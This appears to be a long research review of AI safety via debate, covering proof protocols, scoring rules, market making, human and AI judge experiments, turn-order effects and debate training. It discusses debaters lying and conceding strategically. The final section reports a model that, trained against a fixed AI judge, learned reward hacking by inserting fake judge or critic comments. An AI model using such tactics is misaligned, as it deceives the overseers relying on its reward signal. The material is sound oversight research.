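Developers still have to draw a conclusion when Alice survives many runs, but they can base it on a calculated probability rather than a guess about why Bob kept quiet. In the restaurant example with three levels, a wrong Alice would survive 46 runs less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that Bob picks parts as the rules require. When the combining rule is as simple as a majority vote, developers could have an ordinary program pick the parts instead, since it would not try to protect Alice.

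Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is not quite true of a single run, because a Bob who knew where Alice's mistake was would do better to pick that part than to pick at random. But picking at random requires no such knowledge, and with enough runs it almost always catches her mistake. The guarantee holds for each individual question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees only that answers are right on average.

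#### What the sensitivity limit costs

Li and colleagues also use sensitivity to derive a lower bound on the number of human judgements. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every division in a tree with d levels. However the checker plans which final questions to ask, some set of mistakes would reverse the main answer and probably go undetected. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob's help and chooses each question in light of earlier answers. To be right 95% of the time, the checker needs at least 0.9ρᵈ judgements. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is 58, compared with about 190 in the protocol.

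Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree by asking the judge a single question, but a debater then has to work through the whole tree.

Long proofs in which every step must be true remain a problem. Alice can keep within a limit of 2 by repeatedly cutting a 128-step proof in half. But after seven divisions, a false proof may lose only one run in 128. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 380 runs, so the judge would do better to check all 128 steps.

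### Scoring every statement

Demski's scoring rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* is meant to ensure that debaters need to look at most one reply ahead. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing rebuttal, and the debater it defeats loses 2. The judge scores each new statement on its merits, as if nobody would overturn it.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with $100 they have found. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for their colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each AI has made one convincing rebuttal and received one, so each finishes with a score of −1.

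Because the points are added together, a debater who has told one lie gains nothing extra by defending it. In an ordinary zero-sum debate with a single verdict, however, a liar has to contest every claim to have even a slim chance of winning.

Demski assumes that every bad argument has a rebuttal that would convince the judge, and that every bad rebuttal has one too. If both debaters are honest and the debate usually continues, neither gains by switching to lies, so honesty is an equilibrium.

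#### What if the opponent concedes to a lie?

This argument relies on the opponent exposing the lie. If the opponent does so with probability r, a lie that convinces the judge earns 1 − 2r points on average, so the debater benefits from lying whenever r is below one half.

Suppose Alice has just told such a lie. Bob has already lost 2 points, and conceding won't recover them. He can earn 1 by exposing her, but he loses another 2 if she answers with a second lie that convinces the judge. If he thinks a convincing second lie is more likely than not, he does better by conceding, and the first lie stands. Demski recognises that if lies are hard to refute and opponents mostly don't try to refute them, debaters can lie as much as they like.

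Bob has no clear choice by Pycia and Troyan's one-step standard. If he rebuts the lie and plans to concede at his next turn, he may finish with +1 or −1 from here, while conceding now gives him 0. Making one more true statement can leave a debater worse off, whereas a bidder who stays in an ascending auction for one more step can still leave without a loss. Bob therefore has to estimate whether Alice will reply, which depends on what she expects him to do next. Looking one reply ahead is enough only if he already expects honest play.

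Demski roughly estimates that debaters will move towards honesty only if convincing lies are more than twice as hard to produce as true refutations. Shah's earlier objection also applies, since no scoring rule can separate truth from falsehood if every argument has some convincing reply.

The judge doesn't need nested inferences to score a statement, but an answer may survive only because a debater conceded. Debaters in the honest equilibrium concede as soon as they can, so an early concession can occur in both honest and dishonest play. The judge must also be able to assess the opening answer on its merits. A judge who can add only two numbers can't assess a proposed sum of eight, and Demski expects his version to settle only questions in NP. He suggests extending it by letting the judge start further debates about parts of the question.

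Training may be simpler, however. A statement's reward depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next reply, so developers don't need debaters that plan long exchanges. If developers had a tool to detect lying inside a model, they could also penalise every lie. In an ordinary debate, penalising every lie might stall training, because one debater usually has to defend a false answer.

### Predicting where the judge will end up

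Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two opponents with models that do different jobs. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will believe at the end of the process. The other, the adversary, makes whatever statement would change that estimate most. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing, and then the person reads all the statements and gives an opinion. Training rewards the predictor for matching that opinion and the adversary for how much each statement changes the estimate.

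Suppose the predictor initially gives a used car a 60% chance of being reliable. The adversary produces an accident report, and the prediction falls to 30%. The adversary then produces repair records, which raise the prediction to 45%, and has nothing else that would change it. The person reads both documents and also estimates 45%. After enough training on similar cases, the predictor should start at 45%, because it has learned what evidence the adversary would produce. Developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor alone.

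Hubinger compares this to a prediction market in which a trader can influence the outcome. Whenever an action would move the probability away from the current price, the trader can profit by buying shares and taking that action. A stable price suggests that no such action remains.

In this design, the adversary must not look ahead. If it cared about later rewards, it could release information in small pieces to earn more in total. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage because he expects it to be easier to check than the requirement that an ordinary debater care only about the current debate. Developers would need to detect whether the adversary plans beyond its next statement, rather than work out how far a debater's planning extends.

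The predictor has the harder task of forecasting the result of the whole exchange, though it doesn't choose any of the arguments. The person only has to give an opinion after reading everything, and doesn't have to interpret silence. But whoever later relies on the predictor must trust that the adversary found the important arguments during training.

The same adversary argues for both sides, so it can gain from exposing its own earlier lies. Hubinger would let it question saved copies of itself, as in cross-examination. If it had claimed that the accident report was forged, it could later show that this was false and move the prediction back. Once the predictor learns that such lies are always exposed, the lies no longer change its estimate. This works only if the person finds the exposure more convincing than the lie.

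The first reply to Hubinger's post argues that market making settles questions in NP, whereas debate can settle those in PSPACE. To check the sum of a million numbers, a debate needs only 20 rounds to reach a pair that the judge can add. In market making, the person has no reason to trust the adversary's claimed total for half of the list, so the adversary has to show every addition, nearly a million of them. The reply also points out that the adversary looks for the most persuasive arguments, which may not be the most relevant, and that a person can stop changing their mind while still wrong.

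### Accepting only what passes a check

Bob's part in the random-check debate can be so mechanical that some protocols drop the second AI. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one person questions one language model and accepts its claim only after the claim passes enough checks. A good explanation counts as evidence only if the person can use it in a check that a false claim would have a known chance of failing.

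The person keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Suppose a false claim passes a check with a probability of at most q, and the person carries out the check correctly with a probability of at least c. A mistaken check might pass anything, so the overall chance of a false pass is at most

1 − c(1 − q)

Each pass divides the score by this number. After a single failure, the review ends and the person rejects the claim. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. If the score hasn't reached that threshold within an agreed number of rounds, the person also rejects the claim.

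Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the risk at or below δ whatever strategy the model uses, including one that adapts to the questions. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average from one check to the next. When δ is 5%, the threshold is 20, and a score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it.

One suitable check is Freivalds' check, a shortcut for verifying the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The person multiplies by a random column of zeros and ones instead of repeating the whole multiplication, and a wrong product fails at least half of the time. If the person makes no mistakes, the score doubles with each pass, reaching 32 after five. If the person does 99% of checks correctly, five passes are still enough, and the person accepts a true product at least 95% of the time as long as the model answers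 properly.

#### When a false claim has only one flaw

Their main example works less well. A model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Suppose 20 requirements must hold, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organiser checks one at random in each round. If exactly one requirement fails, a round catches it only 5% of the time. At the same level of human reliability, it takes 60 passes to reach the threshold. The guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule falls to 55%, because every check gives the organiser another opportunity to make a mistake. With a list this short, the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements in order.

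The sensitivity limit in Li and colleagues' protocol addresses this weakness. A claim that fails if any of its 20 parts is false has a sensitivity of 20. An isolated mistake is no easier to find with one AI than with two.

The organiser may also want to follow a suspicion instead of picking at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if a fixed share of rounds, chosen at random, still use a check with a known success rate. If half the rounds use Freivalds' check and the others catch no errors, the required number of passes rises from 5 to 11.

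Neither the person nor the model has to look ahead, and the person never has to ask why the model left something out, because a response that doesn't meet a check's requirements fails. Whoever designs the checks has to do that thinking beforehand and show how often a false claim would fail and how reliably people carry out each check. Showing this may be impossible for questions such as whether a research plan is wise.

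The single-AI protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* gives people a smaller role. An efficient program does the checking and uses only a few human judgements, which count as correct by definition. Li and colleagues explain that this works if errors in a small fraction of those judgements would not change the result, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Developers also have to specify the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can divide her argument as the debate proceeds.

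Zhang and colleagues tried a looser form of questioning on two sets of very difficult exam questions, with a second language model replacing the person as verifier. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

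## How accurate are judges in practice, and does turn order change it?

In two experiments, human judges who couldn't read the story being debated picked the right answer 84% and 88% of the time. Debate has helped much less when judges could see everything the debaters could. Few experiments have compared turn orders. One found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker, and another found no effect on accuracy, though both could be right.

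None of these experiments was designed to measure judges' inference depth. In most of them, the judge read a short, finished debate and evaluated the arguments on their merits. The AI debaters were language models following written instructions. The next section covers debaters trained by reinforcement learning.

### When the judge can't read the story

Early results were discouraging. The 2019 physics debates at OpenAI fell short of their 90% target. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write short debates about hard reading-comprehension questions, with one turn each in one experiment and two in another. Neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

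*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with experienced debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories and came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew.

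Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then took turns. Each could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. If debate made no difference, chance would produce an accuracy gap that large about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies.

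In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions from the same collection, but their debaters were language models. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

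| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debates between AI systems had no advantage over consultancy in the first experiment but a clear advantage in the second. In the first, the GPT-4 debaters quoted only about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. In the second, the debaters wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. That may explain the improvement, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

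In both experiments, the opponent probably helped mainly by bringing out evidence. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and in about half of all mistaken consultancies the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply it. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges weren't simply reading the whole story piece by piece.

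As Milgrom and Roberts's analysis would suggest, a judge can do well here without any foresight, because one quotation may settle the question.

### Judges who stop too soon

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment did have to look ahead in one way, to decide whether another round was worthwhile. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 70% sure of an answer. If they stop, they can expect a score of −0.88. If another round would leave them 80% sure of one answer or the other, they can expect −0.72 before the penalty and −0.77 after it, so they should continue. A judge who is already 95% sure and expects to reach 96% should stop, because the gain would be slightly less than the 0.05 penalty.

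To decide well when to end a debate, a judge has to estimate how the losing debater would reply. In six of the about 24 wrong verdicts (25%), the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could refute the other. In another two (8%), the judge changed their mind and stopped immediately, before anyone could answer the new reasoning.

These judges failed to ask "What would the other side say to that?", which takes only one step of reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round or after a judge changes their mind. Judges would then see the other side's reply instead of having to predict it, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the eight verdicts another round would have corrected.

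Other mistakes were more common. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed or misused important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. A wrong verdict could have several causes. More foresight from the judge wouldn't have helped much with either problem.

There is also weak evidence that judges draw inferences from silence. Consultants quoted 402 characters of new material per round, while the two debaters together quoted 362. Michael and colleagues hypothesize that debaters needed less evidence because a claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it. A judge who reasons this way would be making an inference of depth 1. But consultants may have quoted more for other reasons.

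Unlike the 2019 judges, these judges weren't told how to treat an unchallenged claim. The researchers asked them to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and didn't tell them to punish every lie. The judges still tended to rule strongly against debaters they caught in an obvious lie. The judges also learned the right answer after every debate, which is the kind of feedback that made receivers more sceptical in the disclosure experiments.

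Even with feedback, judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time.

### When the judge sees everything the debaters see

A superhuman AI may know facts its supervisors don't, and it may also reason better about facts they both have. To test the second advantage, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

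Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is a weak standard, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. A better test is whether the judge does better with a debate than without any help. When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge did. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better.
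- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

In experiments with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. This suggests that the benefit in the story experiments came more from debaters passing on evidence than from judges understanding the arguments better.

Kenton and colleagues also tested what happens when an AI system chooses which answer to defend. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the questions without an article or a picture. When it argued alone, judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. Catching wrong choices matters a great deal in training, because a judge who approves a wrong answer rewards the system for giving it.

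Asking AI judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no significant difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. The result doesn't show whether the judges used the extra reasoning to consider how the debaters would have continued. The models are also old, and newer judges might make better use of the extra steps.

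### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. In their setup, one model, the proposer, answers a question. Another, the critic, has no assigned side and says whether it agrees and why. Both then make further statements simultaneously, with the proposer defending its answer, and a weaker model judges whether that answer is correct.

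The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers paired each strong model with a weaker judge from the same company, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two, compared with a version of consultancy in which the consultant chose its own answer.

Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. One judge that didn't benefit was gpt-oss-20B, an openly available OpenAI model. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, mostly summarising the critic's view instead. The researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis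 because they had only five pairings.

The critic's agreement is close to what earlier sections called an unchallenged claim, except that it is explicit, so a judge should ask how likely the critic was to find a flaw if there was one. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, suggests that judges often failed to do this. In three pairings, judges judged 78% to 90% of cases correctly when the critic was right, but only 47% to 56% when it was wrong. In the earlier experiments, most of the critics' mistakes came from approving wrong answers. The questions that critics got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but the researchers suspected that judges were largely adopting the critic's opinion.

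A commenter who had run earlier debate experiments objected that this format isn't really debate, because the critic can agree, and that it looks more like a grading system with an assistant. Debate as a safety method has to work when one side is trying to win with a false answer. The objection also limits what we can learn from the experiment about silence, since a critic that agrees when it sees no flaw gives the judge different evidence from a dishonest debater that keeps quiet because it expects to lose.

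### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments on 507 people who did. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false general belief about their subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

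Each participant first chose between a true and a false statement about the subject. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three simultaneous turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

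Debate probably did change people's minds for the better, but the final accuracy was low. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 at first and 53 at the end, which isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. It also isn't clearly better than consultancy's final result, which corresponds to 39 out of 80. The story experiments, with their 84% and 88%, were easier because judges had nothing to unlearn and a genuine quotation could settle the question.

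Two simple measures improved on a single verdict:

- **Setting aside unsure judges.** In a larger group that included the people who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3% were right after reading it. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but they were little more than a quarter of the group.
- **Voting.** When the researchers combined individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges brought it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing, with accuracy at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

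AI judges' results were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the larger models already picked the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time, so debate could help only a little. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

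For a fairer comparison with people, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Two of the five larger models then improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but both gained less than people did. The other three barely changed. However, a model told to hold a false belief may defend it because of the instruction, so these judges may not be a good stand-in for mistaken people.

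Voting didn't significantly help panels made up of copies of one AI model. Copies tend to share misconceptions, which a vote can't correct.

The human judges read a finished debate of fixed length and never had to interpret a concession or decide whether to continue. The experiment therefore tests whether people can weigh opposing arguments against a prior belief. That skill matters for debate but doesn't require looking ahead.

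### Does the second speaker have an advantage?

The judge may favour whichever argument comes first or last on the page, separately from any effect of the second speaker's chance to reply. Having the debaters write simultaneously doesn't remove this bias, because one argument still has to appear first.

Khan and colleagues found strong position biases in their AI judges. They had each AI judge decide every debate twice, with the debaters' texts in opposite orders. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges also often favoured one position, more so in debates than in the other formats. Judging in both orders didn't improve those judges' average accuracy, and the researchers concluded that assigning positions at random was enough.

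*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared simultaneous and sequential debates. Four language models debated 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that a patient's insurance won't cover. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Every pair of models held 290 sequential debates.

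If speaking second made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of these debates and would rarely win more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won well above the number expected by chance. The exception was o3, the strongest debater, against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The last word may explain this, if the judge didn't discount a final statement that nobody could answer.

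However, the way sides were assigned in the sequential debates could also have helped the second speaker. The first speaker chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's earlier answer, and the models often switched sides to suit this judge. But the real judge had no such opinions and was told to be objective. The second speaker got the side that the first had given up, which may often have been easier to defend. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their original answer. The experiment can't separate this effect from the advantage of replying.

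The judge also tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of which debater argued for it. It did so 86% of the time in sequential debates, which suggests that its own opinion often mattered more than the debate. Because questions of opinion have no agreed answer, the experiment can't show whether turn order made the judge less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, and concluded that any advantage from speaking second is unimportant. But average accuracy can hide such an advantage when the honest debater is equally likely to speak first or second.

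In the toy model from the section on turn order, speaking second raised the honest debater's chances by nearly nine percentage points in a single exchange. But choosing the order at random gave the same average as simultaneous debate, so an experimenter who compared only the averages would conclude that order made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues placed the right answer first or second at random, so their result doesn't rule out an advantage for the second speaker. To detect one, they would have to report accuracy separately for debates in which the honest debater spoke first and those in which it spoke second. It would also help to repeat Carro and colleagues' experiment with assigned sides and questions that have right answers.

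### Do extra rounds help?

Extra rounds have made little difference to judges' accuracy when the AI debaters had no special training. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they cut debates from three turns to one, and they report that Khan and colleagues found the same with the science-fiction stories.

Elasky and colleagues give the most detailed comparison, which includes mathematics, code and logic problems. They tested four formats, in which the judge saw the proposer's answer alone, the answer with a longer defence, the answer with the critic's opening statement, or the full debate with two more rounds of statements from both sides.

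The reported score is macro-F1, the average of two scores that measure how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. It penalises judges who approve everything. If 60.8% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
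|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
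| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The full debate did better than a single critique in four rows and worse in the other four, and the average difference was less than 0.01. In the three pairings from the original paper where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw the later statements.

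The table also shows that debate's apparent benefit depends on the comparison. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did much better with a full debate than with an answer and a defence, but did just as well with the answer alone. The defence had misled the judge into approving wrong answers, and the critic only undid that effect. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, in which debate still beat consultancy by about 11 percentage points on logic and by 7.6 on code for the stronger Qwen pairing. On mathematics, the gains were between 1.5 and 5 points.

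If perfect players had produced these debates, extra rounds should often have mattered, as they did in the toy model. The experiments found no such effect. One explanation is that the first critique already contained the decisive point, as when a critic names an input that makes a program fail. The judge can check that in one step, and there is nothing more to argue about. Another is that untrained debaters repeat themselves instead of using later rounds to corner the opponent. Kenton and colleagues thought that training might change this. (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 paper on debaters trained to win, suggests that an extra turn can help more when the judge is weaker.)

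Extra rounds can matter to human judges, as the evidence from the six who stopped after one round in Michael and colleagues' experiment suggests. The debaters were skilled and the judges couldn't see the story, so a second round could reveal a passage that changed a judge's mind. But the judges chose when to stop, so we can't tell how much the length itself mattered. People tend to stop early when they think the answer is obvious, and some of these judges may have been too confident for another round to help.

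### What happens as the gap widens?

Researchers can widen the gap between debaters and judge by using stronger debaters or weaker judges, and the two changes have had different effects.

Khan and colleagues made the debaters stronger and measured their persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. Stronger models gained more from arguing for the right answer than weaker ones did. When two copies of a model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because those consultants were also better at lying. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern for debate across more tasks, but the effect was small, especially when the judge had access to all the information.

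These results depend on the honest debater improving along with the dishonest one. They also come from models that their developers had trained to be honest, which may make them poor at defending false answers.

Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B, the weakest judges in two of the experiments, gained little or nothing from debate. A judge apparently needs to be able to check a critic's point once the critic has made it. In the post, Elasky and colleagues describe this as a minimum level of capability that depends on the subject.

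*Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, measured how oversight changes with the gap in Elo ratings across four games, including debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate when the gap was the same in each game. But in all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### How could someone measure inference depth?

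The experiments above can't show how many nested inferences a judge draws, because almost none of the debates ended in a way that required the judge to draw any. Most of the experiments used a fixed number of rounds, and Carro and colleagues told their debaters they weren't allowed to concede. A judge could be right 88% of the time with an inference depth of zero if the debaters had already quoted the decisive passage.

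A direct test of a judge's depth would need debates that stop before the judge can check anything. The debate over eight numbers could be used for this if the list were made too long for the judge to add up alone. Experimenters could end some debates when Alice accepts Bob's figure for the last pair, others when she accepts his figure for the last four numbers, and so on. A judge who decides for Bob in the first case but guesses in the second has depth 1.

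The judge would also have to know how well the debaters play. Otherwise, experimenters couldn't distinguish a judge who guesses because they doubt Alice's foresight from one who can't follow the reasoning. Experimenters could tell judges that the debaters use backward induction, as Johnson, Camerer and colleagues told subjects about the computer programs in their bargaining experiment. The experimenters could then give half the judges a short lesson in backward induction and see whether those judges could interpret earlier concessions.

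## Does training reach the equilibrium the proofs assume?

Nobody has shown that training reaches the equilibrium the proofs assume. Training has made AI debaters better at winning, and in some experiments it has made judges more accurate or harder to fool. But the debates lasted only a few turns, the judges were AI models, and some debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### How training can replace backward induction

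AI debaters learn by playing many debates against copies of themselves, and reinforcement learning makes a statement more likely if it earned more reward than the alternatives. They don't look ahead and solve the debate from its last statement to its first, but training can still teach them the moves in that order. In the three-move vacation debate, an untrained Alice might answer "Bali" with the passport problem only one time in ten. Those replies win, so she learns to make them more often. Bali then starts to lose, and Bob stops suggesting it. Alaska becomes a reliable opening for Alice only after that.

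Training may not reach an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters may not be able to find a winning strategy even when one exists. They may also fail to settle on any strategy. In the example of the driver and the warehouse, each debater can keep switching to whatever beats the opponent's last choice. Each switch helps the debater who makes it, but the two can cycle through the same strategies instead of learning to randomise. A guarantee about equilibrium applies only if training gets close to one.

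### Why long arguments are hard to learn

Suppose Alice gives a false total for a list of about a million numbers, and the judge can add only two. Alice repeatedly splits the list in half and gives a total for each half, and Bob picks which half to dispute. He has to pick a half with a false total 19 times in a row to reach a pair the judge can check. If he picks at random, he succeeds in about one debate in 524,000, so he gets almost no practice at winning. Developers could make this easier to learn by starting with debates that have only the last choice left. Bob has an even chance of getting that choice right, and once he has learned it, they can add the one before it.

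Either way, the judge has to reward Bob for reaching the bottom. Suppose the judge loses patience after two rounds and guesses. Bob then wins 50% of his debates whether he always picks the right half or picks at random. Every choice earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. If the judge also dislikes long arguments and decides for Bob in only 45% of them, training teaches him to avoid them.

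A judge who cannot reason enough steps ahead causes the same problem. If Alice drops the argument many rounds before the end and the judge then guesses, Bob gains nothing from having started a sound refutation. Demski raises a similar objection about early training, when the judge and the debaters each need the other to become reliable first.

### Learning to quote the story

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to report that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. They write that the self-play project Anthropic described in 2023 had found no significant improvement.

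Their debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, first trained on transcripts of earlier debates. They argued about stories from QuALITY that the judge couldn't read. Each debate had two rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote their statements at the same time. They read each other's opening statements before writing their second. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts.

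The researchers had a debater write two versions of its opening and two follow-ups to each, then used rewards to decide which statements to encourage. Each follow-up's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater, and each opening's reward was the average for its follow-ups. This resembles backward induction, except that backward induction would give an opening the reward of its better follow-up, because the debater would choose that one. If the two follow-ups earn 0.9 and 0.3, the opening gets 0.6 instead of 0.9. The two methods agree only once the debater reliably writes the better follow-up.

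The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against its version from before self-play. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' rewards never depended on the right answers. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no clear improvement.

The researchers also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy. These averages cover models from different stages of training:

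| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants, in separate sessions | 72% |
| Two consultants' arguments side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges did just as well with one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, so replies seemed to add little. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from judges seeing a case for both answers. The debaters did learn to use evidence. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the earlier version did, while the trained consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debaters' win rates with the judge they had trained on were also close to their win rates with a different AI judge, which suggests that they had not just learned the first judge's weaknesses.

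### Keeping a weaker judge useful

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained stronger models on problems like those in an American high-school competition. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Alice solves a problem, and Bob argues that her answer is wrong. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family plays both roles. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on each debate, and if six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

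When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if they came from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her answers contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

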